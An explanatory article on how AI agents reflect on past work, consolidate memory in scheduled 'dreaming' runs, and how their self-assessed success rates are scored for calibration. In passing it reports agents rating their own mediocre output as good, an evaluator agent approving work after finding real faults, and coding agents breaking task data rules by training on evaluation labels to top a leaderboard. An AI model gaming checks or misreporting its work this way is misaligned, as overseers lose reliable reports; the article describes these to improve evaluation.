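# Self-reflection and capability self-assessment in AI agents

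## What reflection and self-assessment mean for an AI agent

Self-reflection in an AI agent is a step in which the agent reads a record of its own work and writes a judgement or a lesson about it. Capability self-assessment is the agent's statement of how likely it is to succeed, or to have succeeded, at a task or a kind of task. Psychologists have studied both in people since the 1970s under the name metacognition. Since about 2023, researchers have applied the term to language models, the programs trained on large amounts of text that underlie chatbots and agents. Companies now sell reflection as a feature. For example, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and edits its stored notes.

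### An agent, its context and its memory

A large language model (LLM) takes text and continues it. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is an ordinary program, such as a command that opens a file or runs a test, which the model calls by writing a request in a fixed format. Software around the model carries out the request, adds the output to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model writes a final answer.

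Suppose a coding agent maintains the software of an online shop. A user complains that the sales report lists orders placed just after midnight under the previous day. The agent opens the report's code, sees that the system stores times in UTC, an hour behind local time, and adds an hour. It runs the two tests for that code, and both pass. The agent tells the user it is 90% confident that it has fixed the bug. Then the shop's full test suite runs on a server that the agent does not control, and one test fails. The report still lists a July order under the wrong day, because local time is two hours ahead of UTC in summer.

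At each step of such a task, the model works only from its context, which is the text the software supplies for that step. Here the context holds standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the complaint, the files opened so far, and every command with its output. It has a maximum length, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), but the quality of the model's work declines well before the context reaches that length. Anthropic reports that all models become less able to recall details as the context grows, though some decline more gradually, and calls this "context rot". Part of the cause is that the models relate every token to every other, so 10,000 tokens make 100 million pairs. Developers therefore shorten long histories by compaction, in which the model summarises the work so far and continues from the summary. A summary can omit a detail that later turns out to matter, which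 is a problem for reflection because the cause of a failure is often a detail that seemed unimportant at the time.

A model retains nothing from a session after it ends. Its weights, the numbers set by training, do not change through use. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless"; a chat seems continuous only because the software resends the earlier messages with each new one. For agents, this means that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before", according to Anthropic, as quoted by VentureBeat.

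To last, information must therefore be stored as text outside the model and put back into a later context. Here, "memory" means only this process. It can work well for tracking progress through a task. Anthropic describes a Claude model playing Pokémon that kept tallies and maps over thousands of steps, read its own notes after each context reset, and carried on. A lesson is a more ambitious kind of note because it is meant to guide the agent in situations that have not yet arisen.

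A correct lesson in an agent's notes can still have no effect, either because it never loads or because the agent doesn't follow it. Claude Code, a coding agent, loads an index of its own notes at the start of each session, but only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. The agent can choose to open the longer notes that the index points to. Anthropic also warns that the model treats stored instructions as context and is not guaranteed to follow them strictly.

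### Monitoring and control

In 1979, the developmental psychologist John Flavell introduced much of the vocabulary used to study metacognition. He distinguished metacognitive knowledge, which is what people believe about tasks, strategies and their own abilities, from metacognitive experiences, such as suddenly sensing that they haven't understood a page. An agent's capability profile, its set of self-assessments for different kinds of task, is a written analogue of metacognitive knowledge. It is much harder to establish whether a model has anything like metacognitive experiences.

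*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) later gave a more mechanical account that divides cognition into two levels. The object level carries out tasks such as memorising a list. The meta-level holds a model of the object level, but the object level has no model of the meta-level. In monitoring, information moves up and updates the model. In control, information moves down and makes the object level start, continue or stop an action. Nelson and Narens compared monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

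In the shop example, the day's work on the sales report is the object level. At night, a timer starts a new session of the same model, which monitors that work by reading its transcript and the failed test. The session lowers the agent's estimate for date bugs from 90% to 60% and writes a lesson: after any change to dates, run the full test suite before replying, because the tests beside the report contain only winter orders. The new estimate and the lesson are the meta-level's model of the object level. The next morning, a user complains that reminders for summer appointments go out an hour late. The software loads the lesson into a new session, and control occurs if the agent then runs the full suite before it replies.

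Reflection needs both feedback and control. Nelson and Narens described a mechanism that gets no feedback and a "spylike" one that gets information but has no control. The night session is like the first if nobody gives it the test result, and like the second if no later session loads what it writes.

The comparison with human psychology is weaker when it comes to where monitoring gets its information. A person judging whether a name is on the tip of their tongue draws on the same memory that will later produce the name or fail to. The night session can read only what the model wrote when it added one hour, not inspect the computation that led it to do so, much like a second engineer reading a log. A model in the middle of a task might have access to more than its transcript, but that has to be tested with experiments on its internal signals.

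Good control can also be based on bad monitoring. Nelson and Narens recount an experiment in which Nelson and Leonesio told college students to study each item until they were sure they would recall it with complete accuracy. The students stopped when they felt sure, but they recalled 49% on the test. Their rule for stopping was sensible, but they judged their own learning poorly. The coding agent did much the same when it stopped after two passing tests.

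Self-assessments can also be prospective, made before a performance, or retrospective, made after it. Nelson and Narens distinguished three prospective kinds: how hard an item will be to learn, how well one has learned it, and whether one knows an answer one cannot currently recall. They reported that the three were not highly correlated. So one should not expect an agent's estimate before it opens the code and its estimate when it declares the bug fixed to be equally accurate. Nelson and Narens also suspected that people who judge their learning straight after study rely partly on short-term memory, which predicts recall a minute later but not in an exam. In preliminary results, people judged their learning more accurately after a short delay.

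Something similar may happen when an agent grades a fix while its own argument for the fix is still in its context, though the parallel is loose. An Anthropic engineering post from March 2026, about systems built on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, gives some support for this. Agents asked to evaluate their own output tended to praise it confidently even when a human observer could see that it was mediocre. Using a separate agent as the judge did not immediately remove the leniency, but making that agent sceptical was far easier than making the worker critical of its own output. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the size of the problem may have changed.

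### An estimate, an explanation and a change

Research on AI uses terms such as "metacognition" and "reflection" loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that many papers apply "metacognition" to any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its output, often with only a slight connection to the psychology. "Reflection" is also used for several things: an estimate of ability, an explanation of a past result, and a change in later behaviour. People tend to assume that an agent which does well at one does well at the others.

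The estimate, the explanation and the change in behaviour each need a different check. The 60% estimate for date bugs is accurate if the agent fixes about six in ten over many such bugs; a single bug is little evidence either way. An explanation is a claim about causes, so the way to test it is to change only the supposed cause. If replacing the fixed hour with a proper summer-time rule puts the July order on the right day, the fixed hour was the fault. A change in behaviour is visible in what the agent does next, and it is valuable if later work turns out better than it would have without the lesson.

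The agent could correctly estimate a 60% chance of success, yet still wrongly attribute the July failure to a slow test server and stop too soon the next morning, after two tests. Similar problems occur in real systems. Liu and colleagues report that leading models predict their own success better than chance but often don't change their behavior in response. In early runs of the system described in Anthropic's March 2026 post, an evaluator agent identified legitimate faults in an application, then argued that they were minor and approved the work.

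Even a correct explanation may not improve the agent's later work. The night session may identify the fixed hour exactly, while the capability profile still gives 90% and the note sits on line 230 of the index, where no session loads it. Or the note may load, but the late reminders have a different cause, such as a customer's phone that reports the wrong time zone. The note then doesn't help fix the reminders, even though it is still correct about the sales report.

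Behaviour can also improve because of a false diagnosis. Suppose that during the night session the agent wrongly blames the time-zone library and decides to run the full suite after every change that touches it, which is a good habit anyway. The next morning, the suite catches a mistake in the agent's first attempt at the reminder bug, and the agent corrects it. Anyone who looks only at the outcome will be inclined to believe the diagnosis. If the agent also cut its estimate for date bugs to 10% during the session, it is now badly wrong about its ability, even though it is doing better work than before.

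The note may not have caused the better result. A model's output varies from run to run, so a second attempt at fixing a bug sometimes succeeds without any note. To tell whether the note helped, one has to compare the attempt that used it with a memory-free retry, which is another attempt at the same task without any text from the earlier failure.

### Two questions that fluent self-description cannot settle

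Do an agent's estimates match the results recorded by a test or grader outside its control? Do its lessons improve later work more than retrying without memory would?

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) argues that introspective text, such as a note that admits a mistake, names a cause and promises a remedy, is weak evidence that a model has learned something about itself. Models are trained on much of what people have written, including introspective writing, to produce plausible and pleasing responses. They can therefore produce convincing introspection by matching patterns in that text, which in Ackerman's view makes them "almost preternaturally ill-suited to trustworthy self reports". The argument seems to apply especially to coding agents, because programmers often write about why something broke, and a model trained on those accounts can supply a likely cause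 for almost any failure. Instead of relying on self-reports, Ackerman's experiments test whether models act on their confidence, for instance by handing hard questions to a teammate.

Self-reports still have some value. In work summarised by Liu and colleagues, Cash and Oppenheimer found that GPT-5 could describe how it weighed different factors in a decision about as well as people can, while the older GPT-4o could not. But GPT-4o's explanations were also smooth and confident, so someone reading only the explanations would have had little chance of telling which model's account to trust. OpenAI has since released stronger models than either.

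Consistency is also a weak sign that a self-assessment is accurate. In their early experiments, Nelson and Narens had people study a set of items and predict which ones they would later recognise. The answers were coherent and hardly changed on retesting, but they had almost no predictive value. For a while, the researchers compared their subjects' self-knowledge to a fun-house mirror, which gives the same wrong image every time. An agent that answers 90% whenever someone asks about date bugs may likewise be consistent but inaccurate.

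Nelson and Narens's remedy was to study introspection as an imperfect instrument. An astronomer may take a telescope's view as accurate, but a specialist in optics examines the telescope to learn where it distorts. The distortions in introspection matter because, as Nelson and Narens pointed out, a system can use its introspections to alter its behaviour even when they are imperfect. For example, an agent that puts the chance that its fix is correct at 90% has little reason to run the full test suite, and will leave the July order on the wrong day.

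## How scheduled reflection runs, from trigger to stored lesson

The night session at the online shop is one pass through a cycle that most reflecting agents share. Something triggers a review, a model reads records of past work and writes about them, software merges the new text into memory, and a later session loads part of the result. In outline:

```
REFLECT, when the trigger fires:
    old     = copy of memory
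    records = transcripts and test results since the last run
    for each record:
        outcome = external test result, or the model's own verdict if none
        add to estimates: chance of success at this kind of task
        add to lessons:   advice for later tasks
    new = merge(old, estimates, lessons)    # add, combine, replace, delete
    if updates are automatic, or a person approves:
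        memory = new                        # and keep old as a backup

NEXT SESSION, when a task arrives:
    context = instructions + selected entries from memory + task
    run the agent on context
```

The cycle produces self-assessments and lessons. Self-assessments need to be tested against later success rates, and lessons against retries without memory. The two also affect each other. If the lesson about the full test suite works, the agent may go on to fix 80% of date bugs, which would make the 60% estimate too low even if it was accurate when the model wrote it. A fair test therefore needs a log of which version of memory each session loaded.

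Most of the systems described below write lessons, preferences and facts, but don't keep a profile of their success rates. Their self-assessment is usually a yes-or-no judgment about a finished task. This judgment often determines whether the model writes a lesson and what kind.

### From retrying one task to reviewing a day

Two designs from the spring of 2023 contain most of the parts of scheduled reflection. One is *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), which divides the work among an actor, an evaluator and a reflection writer. The actor attempts a task and the evaluator scores the attempt. The reflection writer reads the attempt, the score and any earlier reflections, then writes what went wrong and what to try instead. The actor retries the task with that text in its context, and the loop continues until the evaluator accepts an attempt. Reflection is difficult because the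 score covers the whole attempt, and the reflection writer has to identify which early action led to the later mistakes.

Each reflection started after a sign of failure rather than at a set time, and the sign depended on the task. In a text simulation of household chores, one simple rule was to reflect when the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions. For questions based on Wikipedia, the software compared each answer with the correct one. For programming, the model wrote its own tests. If the model's code doesn't account for summer time, its tests may not check for it either, and then the evaluator accepts a wrong fix and no reflection starts.

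*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) separates introspective reflection, which relies on what the model already knows, from reflection based on outcomes from the environment. The shop's night session is the environmental kind, but only because somebody gives it the failed test.

Reflexion kept just the last one to three reflections, to fit the limited contexts of the time, and used them only for further attempts at the same task. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) applied reflection to whole days of experience. It used GPT-3.5 Turbo to run 25 characters in a simulated town, who were meant to behave believably over time. Software stored what each character saw and did as dated lines of text, and the model rated the importance of each line from 1 to 10. Cleaning a room got a 2 and asking a crush on a date got an 8. A character reflected when the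 ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day.

This kind of trigger responds to how much has happened instead of how much time has passed. But it depends on the model's ratings, so a coding agent that rates a failed test as routine will put off the review it needs.

To reflect, the model read the character's 100 most recent records and wrote three general questions that could be answered from them, such as what a student called Klaus was passionate about. The software retrieved records relevant to each question, including earlier reflections. The model then drew five insights from them and listed the records supporting each one. For example, it concluded that Klaus was dedicated to his research on gentrification, and cited four records.

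Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, calls such a requirement to cite evidence "reflection grounding". If an agent concludes that a tool is unreliable, a reviewer can look up the failures it cites, although those failures may not be typical. If an insight cites an earlier reflection, the reviewer has to follow the citations back to the original observations.

Reflections then competed with ordinary records for space in the context. The software ranked every record by the sum of three numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1:

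score = recency + importance + relevance

Relevance measured how close a record was in meaning to the current situation. Recency fell by 0.5% for every simulated hour since the last retrieval, so a record that went unused for a week dropped to about 43% of its starting value before scaling. Each retrieval restored recency to its starting value, so a reflection that was retrieved often stayed easy to find, whether or not it was true.

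### What a stored lesson contains

Later designs gave lessons more structure so that they could help with tasks other than the ones that produced them. *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) stores routines for agents that navigate websites. The agent's memory starts with documentation of basic actions such as clicking and typing. An induction step then turns the instructions, observations and actions from past tasks into workflows and adds them to the memory to guide later tasks.

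*Auto-Dreamer* (2026), a paper on learning to consolidate memories offline, describes these workflows as abstract templates drawn from successful attempts. One for the coding agent might be to open the report's code, find where it converts times, edit the conversion, and run the nearby tests. The store stays compact because it grows with the variety of routines, not the number of tasks. But the agent's attempt at the shop's bug stopped too early, even though it passed two tests and ended in a confident reply. An induction step that mistook this attempt for a success would store the early stop as part of the routine.

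Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, also store lessons from failures. Each of their entries has a title, a one-sentence description and a longer content field. An entry from the shop might look like this:

- Title: Test date changes across the year
- Description: The tests beside the code may cover only one season.
- Content: After changing how code handles dates, run the full suite before replying, and check that it includes both summer and winter dates.

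After each task, a model labels the attempt a success or a failure without seeing the correct answer. If it chooses success, it must then explain why the attempt worked and extract a strategy. If it chooses failure, it must reflect on the causes and write advice to prevent a repeat. It may write at most three entries per attempt and is instructed not to tie its advice to a particular website or query.

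The same model does the task, judges the result and writes the entries. Ouyang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which all now have much stronger successors. Even a stronger judge would lack some of the evidence, though. Because web pages are long, the record of an attempt contains the agent's reasoning at each step instead of the page it saw. In web tasks the judge also gets the final state of the page, but if the agent misread a page halfway through, the judge will mostly be working from that misreading.

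When a new task arrives, software finds earlier tasks with a similar meaning and adds their entries to the agent's standing instructions. It adds new entries to the store without merging or deleting old ones. Ouyang and colleagues kept this process simple to show what the entries themselves contribute. Over months of use, the store would accumulate contradictory lessons.

Workflows and ReasoningBank entries are advice rather than programs. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) points out that the retrieved text is only an input to a model that still decides each step.

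### Dreaming in Claude Managed Agents

Anthropic launched dreaming on 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). It is part of Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on Anthropic's infrastructure. Dreaming addresses a problem described in Anthropic's *Dreams*: agents write to their memory stores as they work, and duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries build up over many sessions.

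A dream takes one memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 sessions. A Claude model reads them, merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries with the latest value and adds new insights. It can read sessions from several agents, so it may find a recurring mistake that no single agent's history would show. Developers choose how often dreams run.

The model writes to a copy of the store and never changes the original. When it finishes, the developer can attach the new store to later sessions or delete it. Anthropic lets developers choose between automatic updates and human review. With automatic updates, a false lesson can spread by the next morning to every agent that shares the store. Human review is slower, and it works only if the reviewer compares the new store with the old one, because a deleted entry leaves no trace in the new text. The transcript of the dream remains available, so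 a reviewer can check what the model read before it wrote a suspicious entry.

Developers can also guide a dream with written instructions. Anthropic gives the example of focusing on coding-style preferences and ignoring one-off debugging notes. At the shop, a dream given that instruction might well discard the lesson about date bugs.

A more basic problem is that a dream reads only a memory store and session transcripts, with no separate place for test results. At the shop, the full suite ran after the agent had replied, so the transcript ends with two passing tests and an estimate of 90%. Unless the developer adds the failure to a session or to the store, the dream will probably treat the fix as a success.

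Dreaming is still a research preview, but it has changed since launch. In June, Anthropic's *Dreams* listed three supported models, including Claude Opus 4.8, and run times of up to tens of minutes. By November, it listed ten models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and a run could take a few hours.

Claude Code has a similar function. According to the blog mejba.me, it starts automatically once more than 24 hours have passed since the last consolidation and at least five sessions have taken place. An agent could therefore repeat the same mistake in ten sessions in one afternoon before any review starts. The site claudefa.st reproduces a prompt for "a reflective pass over your memory files". The process also reorders the index of notes by relevance and recency and keeps it under 200 lines, the limit for what loads at startup. A lesson on line 230 could then move up into the part that loads if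 the model ranks it highly enough.

### OpenClaw's scheduled jobs, nightly sweep and diary

OpenClaw is open-source software that connects an agent on a user's own computer to chat apps such as WhatsApp. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from Northeastern University's Bau Lab, describes how OpenClaw agents keep their memory in plain text files. Daily notes hold raw events, and a file named MEMORY.md holds what the agent should keep for longer. In the version described there, a "heartbeat" woke the agent about every 30 minutes to check email, look at calendars or do maintenance without a request from the user.

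OpenClaw has since retired the heartbeat as a separate function. Its *Heartbeat migration* explains how existing heartbeats become ordinary scheduled jobs, each with its own prompt, private notes and run history. First-time setup creates one such job, "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes. The agent looks for things that need attention now and replies with a fixed code if there is nothing to report. A different function, which OpenClaw also calls dreaming, reviews past work.

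By default, OpenClaw's *Dreaming* runs at 3 a.m. in three phases. The light phase gathers recent notes and transcripts and removes duplicates, and the REM phase looks for recurring themes. Only the deep phase writes to MEMORY.md. It ranks candidate entries by a weighted score:

| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Relevance when past searches retrieved the entry | 0.30 |
| Number of short-term signals for it | 0.24 |
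| Variety of searches that found it | 0.15 |
| Recency | 0.15 |
| Recurrence over several days | 0.10 |
| Density of concept labels | 0.06 |

A candidate gets a small bonus for appearing in the light and REM phases. It must also reach minimums for score, number of recalls and number of distinct searches. None of these signals measures whether the candidate is true or has helped with a task, so a mistaken note that comes up often will score well, and a correct lesson from a rare failure, such as the summer-time bug, may never reach the minimums.

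A model then decides whether to add each successful candidate, merge it with an existing entry or let it replace one. The model returns only these decisions, and ordinary software assembles the file from the candidates' own text and cites the source of each promoted entry. The software also removes candidates from untrusted sources before the model sees them, and strips recalled memories out of transcripts so that an old entry can't be counted as new evidence for itself.

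The software rejects any rewrite that removes more than a quarter of the existing entries, and it saves a copy of the file before changing it. The limit applies to each rewrite, so seven nightly rewrites at the maximum could remove about 87% of the original entries.

In April, OpenClaw offered separate dreaming modes that ran nightly, every 12 hours or every 6 hours. By June, OpenClaw's *Dreaming* had a single three-phase sweep, which owners had to switch on. It could only append entries to MEMORY.md. The sweep is now on by default and can replace old lessons overnight.

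A sweep with enough material also adds a short narrative entry to a "Dream Diary" in DREAMS.md. The June documentation describes the diary as text for people to read and excludes it from promotion to MEMORY.md. OpenClaw may write an entry even when nothing qualifies for long-term memory. The owner might read a paragraph about date bugs on a night when MEMORY.md did not change, and the agent would be no more likely to run the full suite the next day. Recent entries can serve as context for new ones, so the diary may consistently describe improvement that has no effect on the agent's work. DREAMS.md also records how many entries the sweep added, merged or replaced, which is better evidence of a change. To see what could affect the agent's behavior, the owner has to read MEMORY.md and check what the next session loads.

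### Faults at each step, and the records that reveal them

Faults in this cycle rarely produce an error message. Du notes that when a memory system removes the wrong record from an agent's context, the agent just gives a slightly worse answer. Someone who wants to find the cause needs a record from each step:

| Step | What can go wrong | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The review never runs, or runs after many repeats of the error | Run history, next to the times of failures |
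| Reading | The transcript ends before the test result arrives | List of the review's inputs, next to the test server's log |
| Judging | The model counts a failure as a success | The model's verdicts, next to external results |
| Writing | The lesson names the wrong cause or applies too widely | Citations from the lesson to the events behind it |
| Estimating | The capability profile is too high or too low | Dated estimates, next to later success rates |
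| Merging | A summary loses a detail, or a false entry replaces a true one | Comparison of the old and new versions |
| Approval | A reviewer accepts a plausible but false entry | Log of approvals, with the evidence the reviewer saw |
| Loading | The lesson stays in storage, or an outdated one loads | Full context of the session, or a log of memory reads |
| Acting | The agent loads the lesson and ignores it | Commands the agent ran afterwards |

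Some of these faults are mundane. In June, OpenClaw's nightly sweep depended on the heartbeat, so dreaming never ran for an owner who had turned the heartbeat off. The only sign was the word "blocked" in a status report.

Faults in merging are harder to notice because the new text may read better than the old. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that consolidation can delete the exact identifier or date that a later action needs, while the summary still scores well on tests of overall recall. At the shop, an entry that says "test date changes carefully" might replace the one that mentions winter orders. The agent could follow the new entry and still run only the two nearby tests.

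Ding and colleagues coded 435 works and found that the field concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it, discarding it or recovering from errors. Restoring an earlier memory file is easy, but if a false lesson was active for a week, the agent may have changed code because of it, and later reviews may have built new lessons on the results. To find those changes, the developer needs a log that links each lesson to the sessions that loaded it.

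## Scoring a self-assessment against measured results

After the July failure, the night session cut the agent's estimate for date bugs from 90% to 60%. Nobody can say whether either number is right without deciding what counts as a date bug, how many tries the agent gets and what counts as a fix. The shop's developer can write those choices down before the agent starts:

```
Claim      "I can fix date bugs."
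Tasks      100 date bugs, picked at random from the shop's old tickets
Attempts   one per task, at most 70 tool calls
Success    the full test suite passes on the server
Agent      model version, tools, instructions, version of memory
Forecasts  one probability per task, on file before the first attempt
```

### From a claim to a graded record

The tasks are drawn at random because a developer who picks them by hand may favour bugs that are easy to describe, which are often easy to fix too. The number of attempts, and how many must succeed, can also change the measured success rate. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. An agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average single attempt. Given five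 attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. If that agent said it could do half of these tasks, it would be about right if one success in five attempts were enough, but far too optimistic if all five had to succeed. Much stronger coding models have since appeared, but the choice of rule still matters for any agent whose results vary from run to run.

The agent gives its forecasts before any attempt, in a separate session, because a number given later may reflect the work or its result. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked for the probability and the solution in separate prompts. For short coding tasks, they also turned off the models' hidden reasoning, since a model could otherwise solve the task there before giving its forecast. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) also keeps the forecast out of the process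 that decides when the agent stops, because an agent that has just forecast a 0.3 chance of success might give up early and make the forecast come true. The same scoring works for estimates an agent makes after an attempt, as long as it hasn't seen the grade.

The agent must then try every task, including those it would otherwise decline. If it skipped all the bugs it rated at 60%, the shop would have results only for the ones at 90% and could not tell whether the agent had turned away work it could have done. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this kind of selective labels problem, in which the evidence for judging a way of making decisions comes from the decisions it has already made. If a failed attempt could do damage, the agent can work on a copy of the shop's system.

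Grading has to happen outside the agent's control, and even a hidden test may not be enough. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, then scored each result on a million flights that no agent had seen. In one set of 312 runs, ten broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on the labelled file meant for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. A success rule therefore needs to say what the agent may not do, such as editing the tests, and someone has to check that the agent complied.

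The grader may also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Some tests fail correct solutions for lacking details the instructions never mention, while others check so little that incomplete fixes pass. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an agent that confidently solves a task but is graded against a wrong answer key will look overconfident. They compared results on all 50 tasks of a customer-service benchmark with results on the 26 that passed an audit, and calibration was among the measures that improved most on the audited set. Lax tests can instead hide overconfidence by passing incomplete work.

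The result applies to one combination of model, tools and memory. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka switched three agents to a larger model, one gained more than twice as much as the others. They also note that the company hosting a model can change the version behind its name at any time. The shop should repeat the test after any change it knows about, including a new lesson in memory, and occasionally even when it knows of no change.

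### Four scores and a worked example

A self-assessment can be scored on two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the agent's stated probabilities match its observed success rates. Discrimination is how well the agent gives higher probabilities to tasks it succeeds at than to tasks it fails. Together, four scores measure both qualities. In the formulas, p is the forecast probability of success on a task, y is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, and N is the number of tasks.

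```
Overconfidence = mean(p) − mean(y)
ECE            = sum over bins of (n_bin / N) × |mean(y in bin) − mean(p in bin)|
Brier score    = mean of (p − y)²
AUROC          = P(p_success > p_failure) + ½ × P(p_success = p_failure)
```

Overconfidence is an overall average, so errors in opposite directions cancel. An agent that forecasts a 0.9 chance of success on half its tasks and 0.1 on the rest, and succeeds at 50% of each half, has an overconfidence of 0. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this cancelling by sorting the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and taking the absolute gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by n_bin, the number of tasks in each bin. The same agent has an ECE of 0.4.

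The Brier score is the average squared error, so 0 is perfect and always saying 0.5 gives 0.25. It depends on both calibration and discrimination. It is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that stating the true probability gives a better expected score than stating any other number.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

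Suppose the agent estimates its chance of fixing each of ten date bugs. It estimates 0.9 for six of them and fixes three. It estimates 0.6 for the other four and fixes one.

```
Overconfidence = (6×0.9 + 4×0.6)/10 − 4/10                 = 0.78 − 0.40 = 0.38
ECE            = 6/10 × |0.50 − 0.90| + 4/10 × |0.25 − 0.60| = 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38
Brier score    = (3×0.1² + 3×0.9² + 1×0.4² + 3×0.6²)/10      = 3.70/10     = 0.37
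AUROC          = (9 + ½×12)/24                             = 15/24       = 0.625
```

Overconfidence and ECE are equal here because the agent is too optimistic in both groups. For AUROC, four successes and six failures make 24 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher forecast in nine pairs, the failure has the higher forecast in three, and the other twelve are ties. How ties are counted matters a lot when an agent uses only a few round numbers. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print counts only the pairs in which the success has the higher forecast, which would give 9/24, or 0.375, and make this agent look worse than chance. They also subtract ECE and the Brier score from 1 so that higher is better, so readers comparing papers need to know which version each one reports.

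An agent that said 0.4 about every bug would do better on three of the four scores. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a constant forecast equal to the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated. Here, that forecast has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.24. But all 24 pairs tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, and the developer can't use it to choose which bugs to give the agent.

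A better remedy is to recalibrate by replacing each number the agent states with its measured success rate on the tasks where it stated that number. Here 0.9 becomes 0.5 and 0.6 becomes 0.25.

| Forecasts for the ten bugs | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on six, 0.6 on four | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.625 |
| 0.4 on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 on six, 0.25 on four | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.625 |

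Recalibration doesn't change AUROC because the bugs stay in the same order. It lowers the Brier score by 0.145, but the constant forecast achieves nearly all of that improvement too. The agent's ranking contributes only the last 0.015.

Even that small difference can increase earnings. Barkan and colleagues tested models with work contracts that earned $1 for a success and cost $1 for a failure. Suppose instead that each fix is worth $2 to the shop and each failure costs $1, so a bug is worth attempting if its chance of success is above one in three. With the raw forecasts or the constant 0.4, the agent attempts all ten bugs and the shop gains $2. With the recalibrated forecasts, it attempts the six at 0.5 and skips the four at 0.25, and the shop gains $3.

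A real agent states more than two different numbers, so recalibration usually means fitting a curve. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), a study of agents that act in a physical or simulated environment, uses this one:

```
new p = σ(a × logit(p) + b),  with a ≥ 0
```

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and σ converts the result back into a probability. For the ten date bugs, a is about 0.61 and b is about −1.35. If the agent later gave a probability of 0.8, the curve would adjust it to 0.38.

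A simpler method, temperature scaling, only divides the logit by a constant. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that it beat more elaborate methods on image classification. Temperature scaling wouldn't work for this agent, because dividing can pull 0.6 towards 0.5 but never below it, and the agent fixed only a quarter of those bugs. Correcting its estimates also requires the shift, b.

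The ECE of 0 after recalibration also overstates how well the recalibration works, because the correction was fitted and tested on the same ten results. *EmbodiedMonitor* instead divides the tasks into five groups, fits the curve on four and scores it on the fifth, then repeats this for each group. It keeps all reports about a given task in one group so that the curve is never tested on a task used to fit it.

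### How much the scores vary by chance

Ten tasks are enough to illustrate the calculation but too few to estimate the agent's overconfidence precisely. With four fixes out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's true success rate runs from about 12% to 74%, so its overconfidence could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.66.

AUROC is no more certain. Statisticians often estimate its standard error with a formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982. For an AUROC of A, with s successes and f failures, it is:

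```
SE² = [A(1−A) + (s−1)(A/(2−A) − A²) + (f−1)(2A²/(1+A) − A²)] / (s × f)
```

With four successes and six failures, the standard error is about 0.19, so the 95% range runs from 0.25, which is worse than guessing, to 1, which is a perfect ranking. A hundred bugs with the same proportions would narrow the range to between 0.51 and 0.74, which only just excludes guessing. For comparison, Barkan and colleagues used 1,140 short coding tasks.

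Chance also inflates ECE. If an agent gives itself a 50% chance of fixing each of six bugs and its true success rate on them is 50%, it will often fix two or four instead of three, and the average gap between its forecast and its measured success rate is about 0.16. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. Using fewer, wider bins reduces it but introduces a downward bias. If one bin holds equal numbers of bugs rated 0.6 and 0.9, and the agent fixes 90% of the first group and 60% of the second, the averages match and the ECE is 0, although every forecast is off by 0.3. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that grouping forecasts this way can only lower a model's measured error, however large the sample. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins and tasks.

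Repeated attempts also give different results. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the same agent's score on the same 500 tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across ten runs. Scores varied even with temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, at zero. They tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2, none of which is now close to the most capable models. In the flight-delay experiments, comparing three runs of each agent would have ranked the weaker one higher 28% to 44% of the time.

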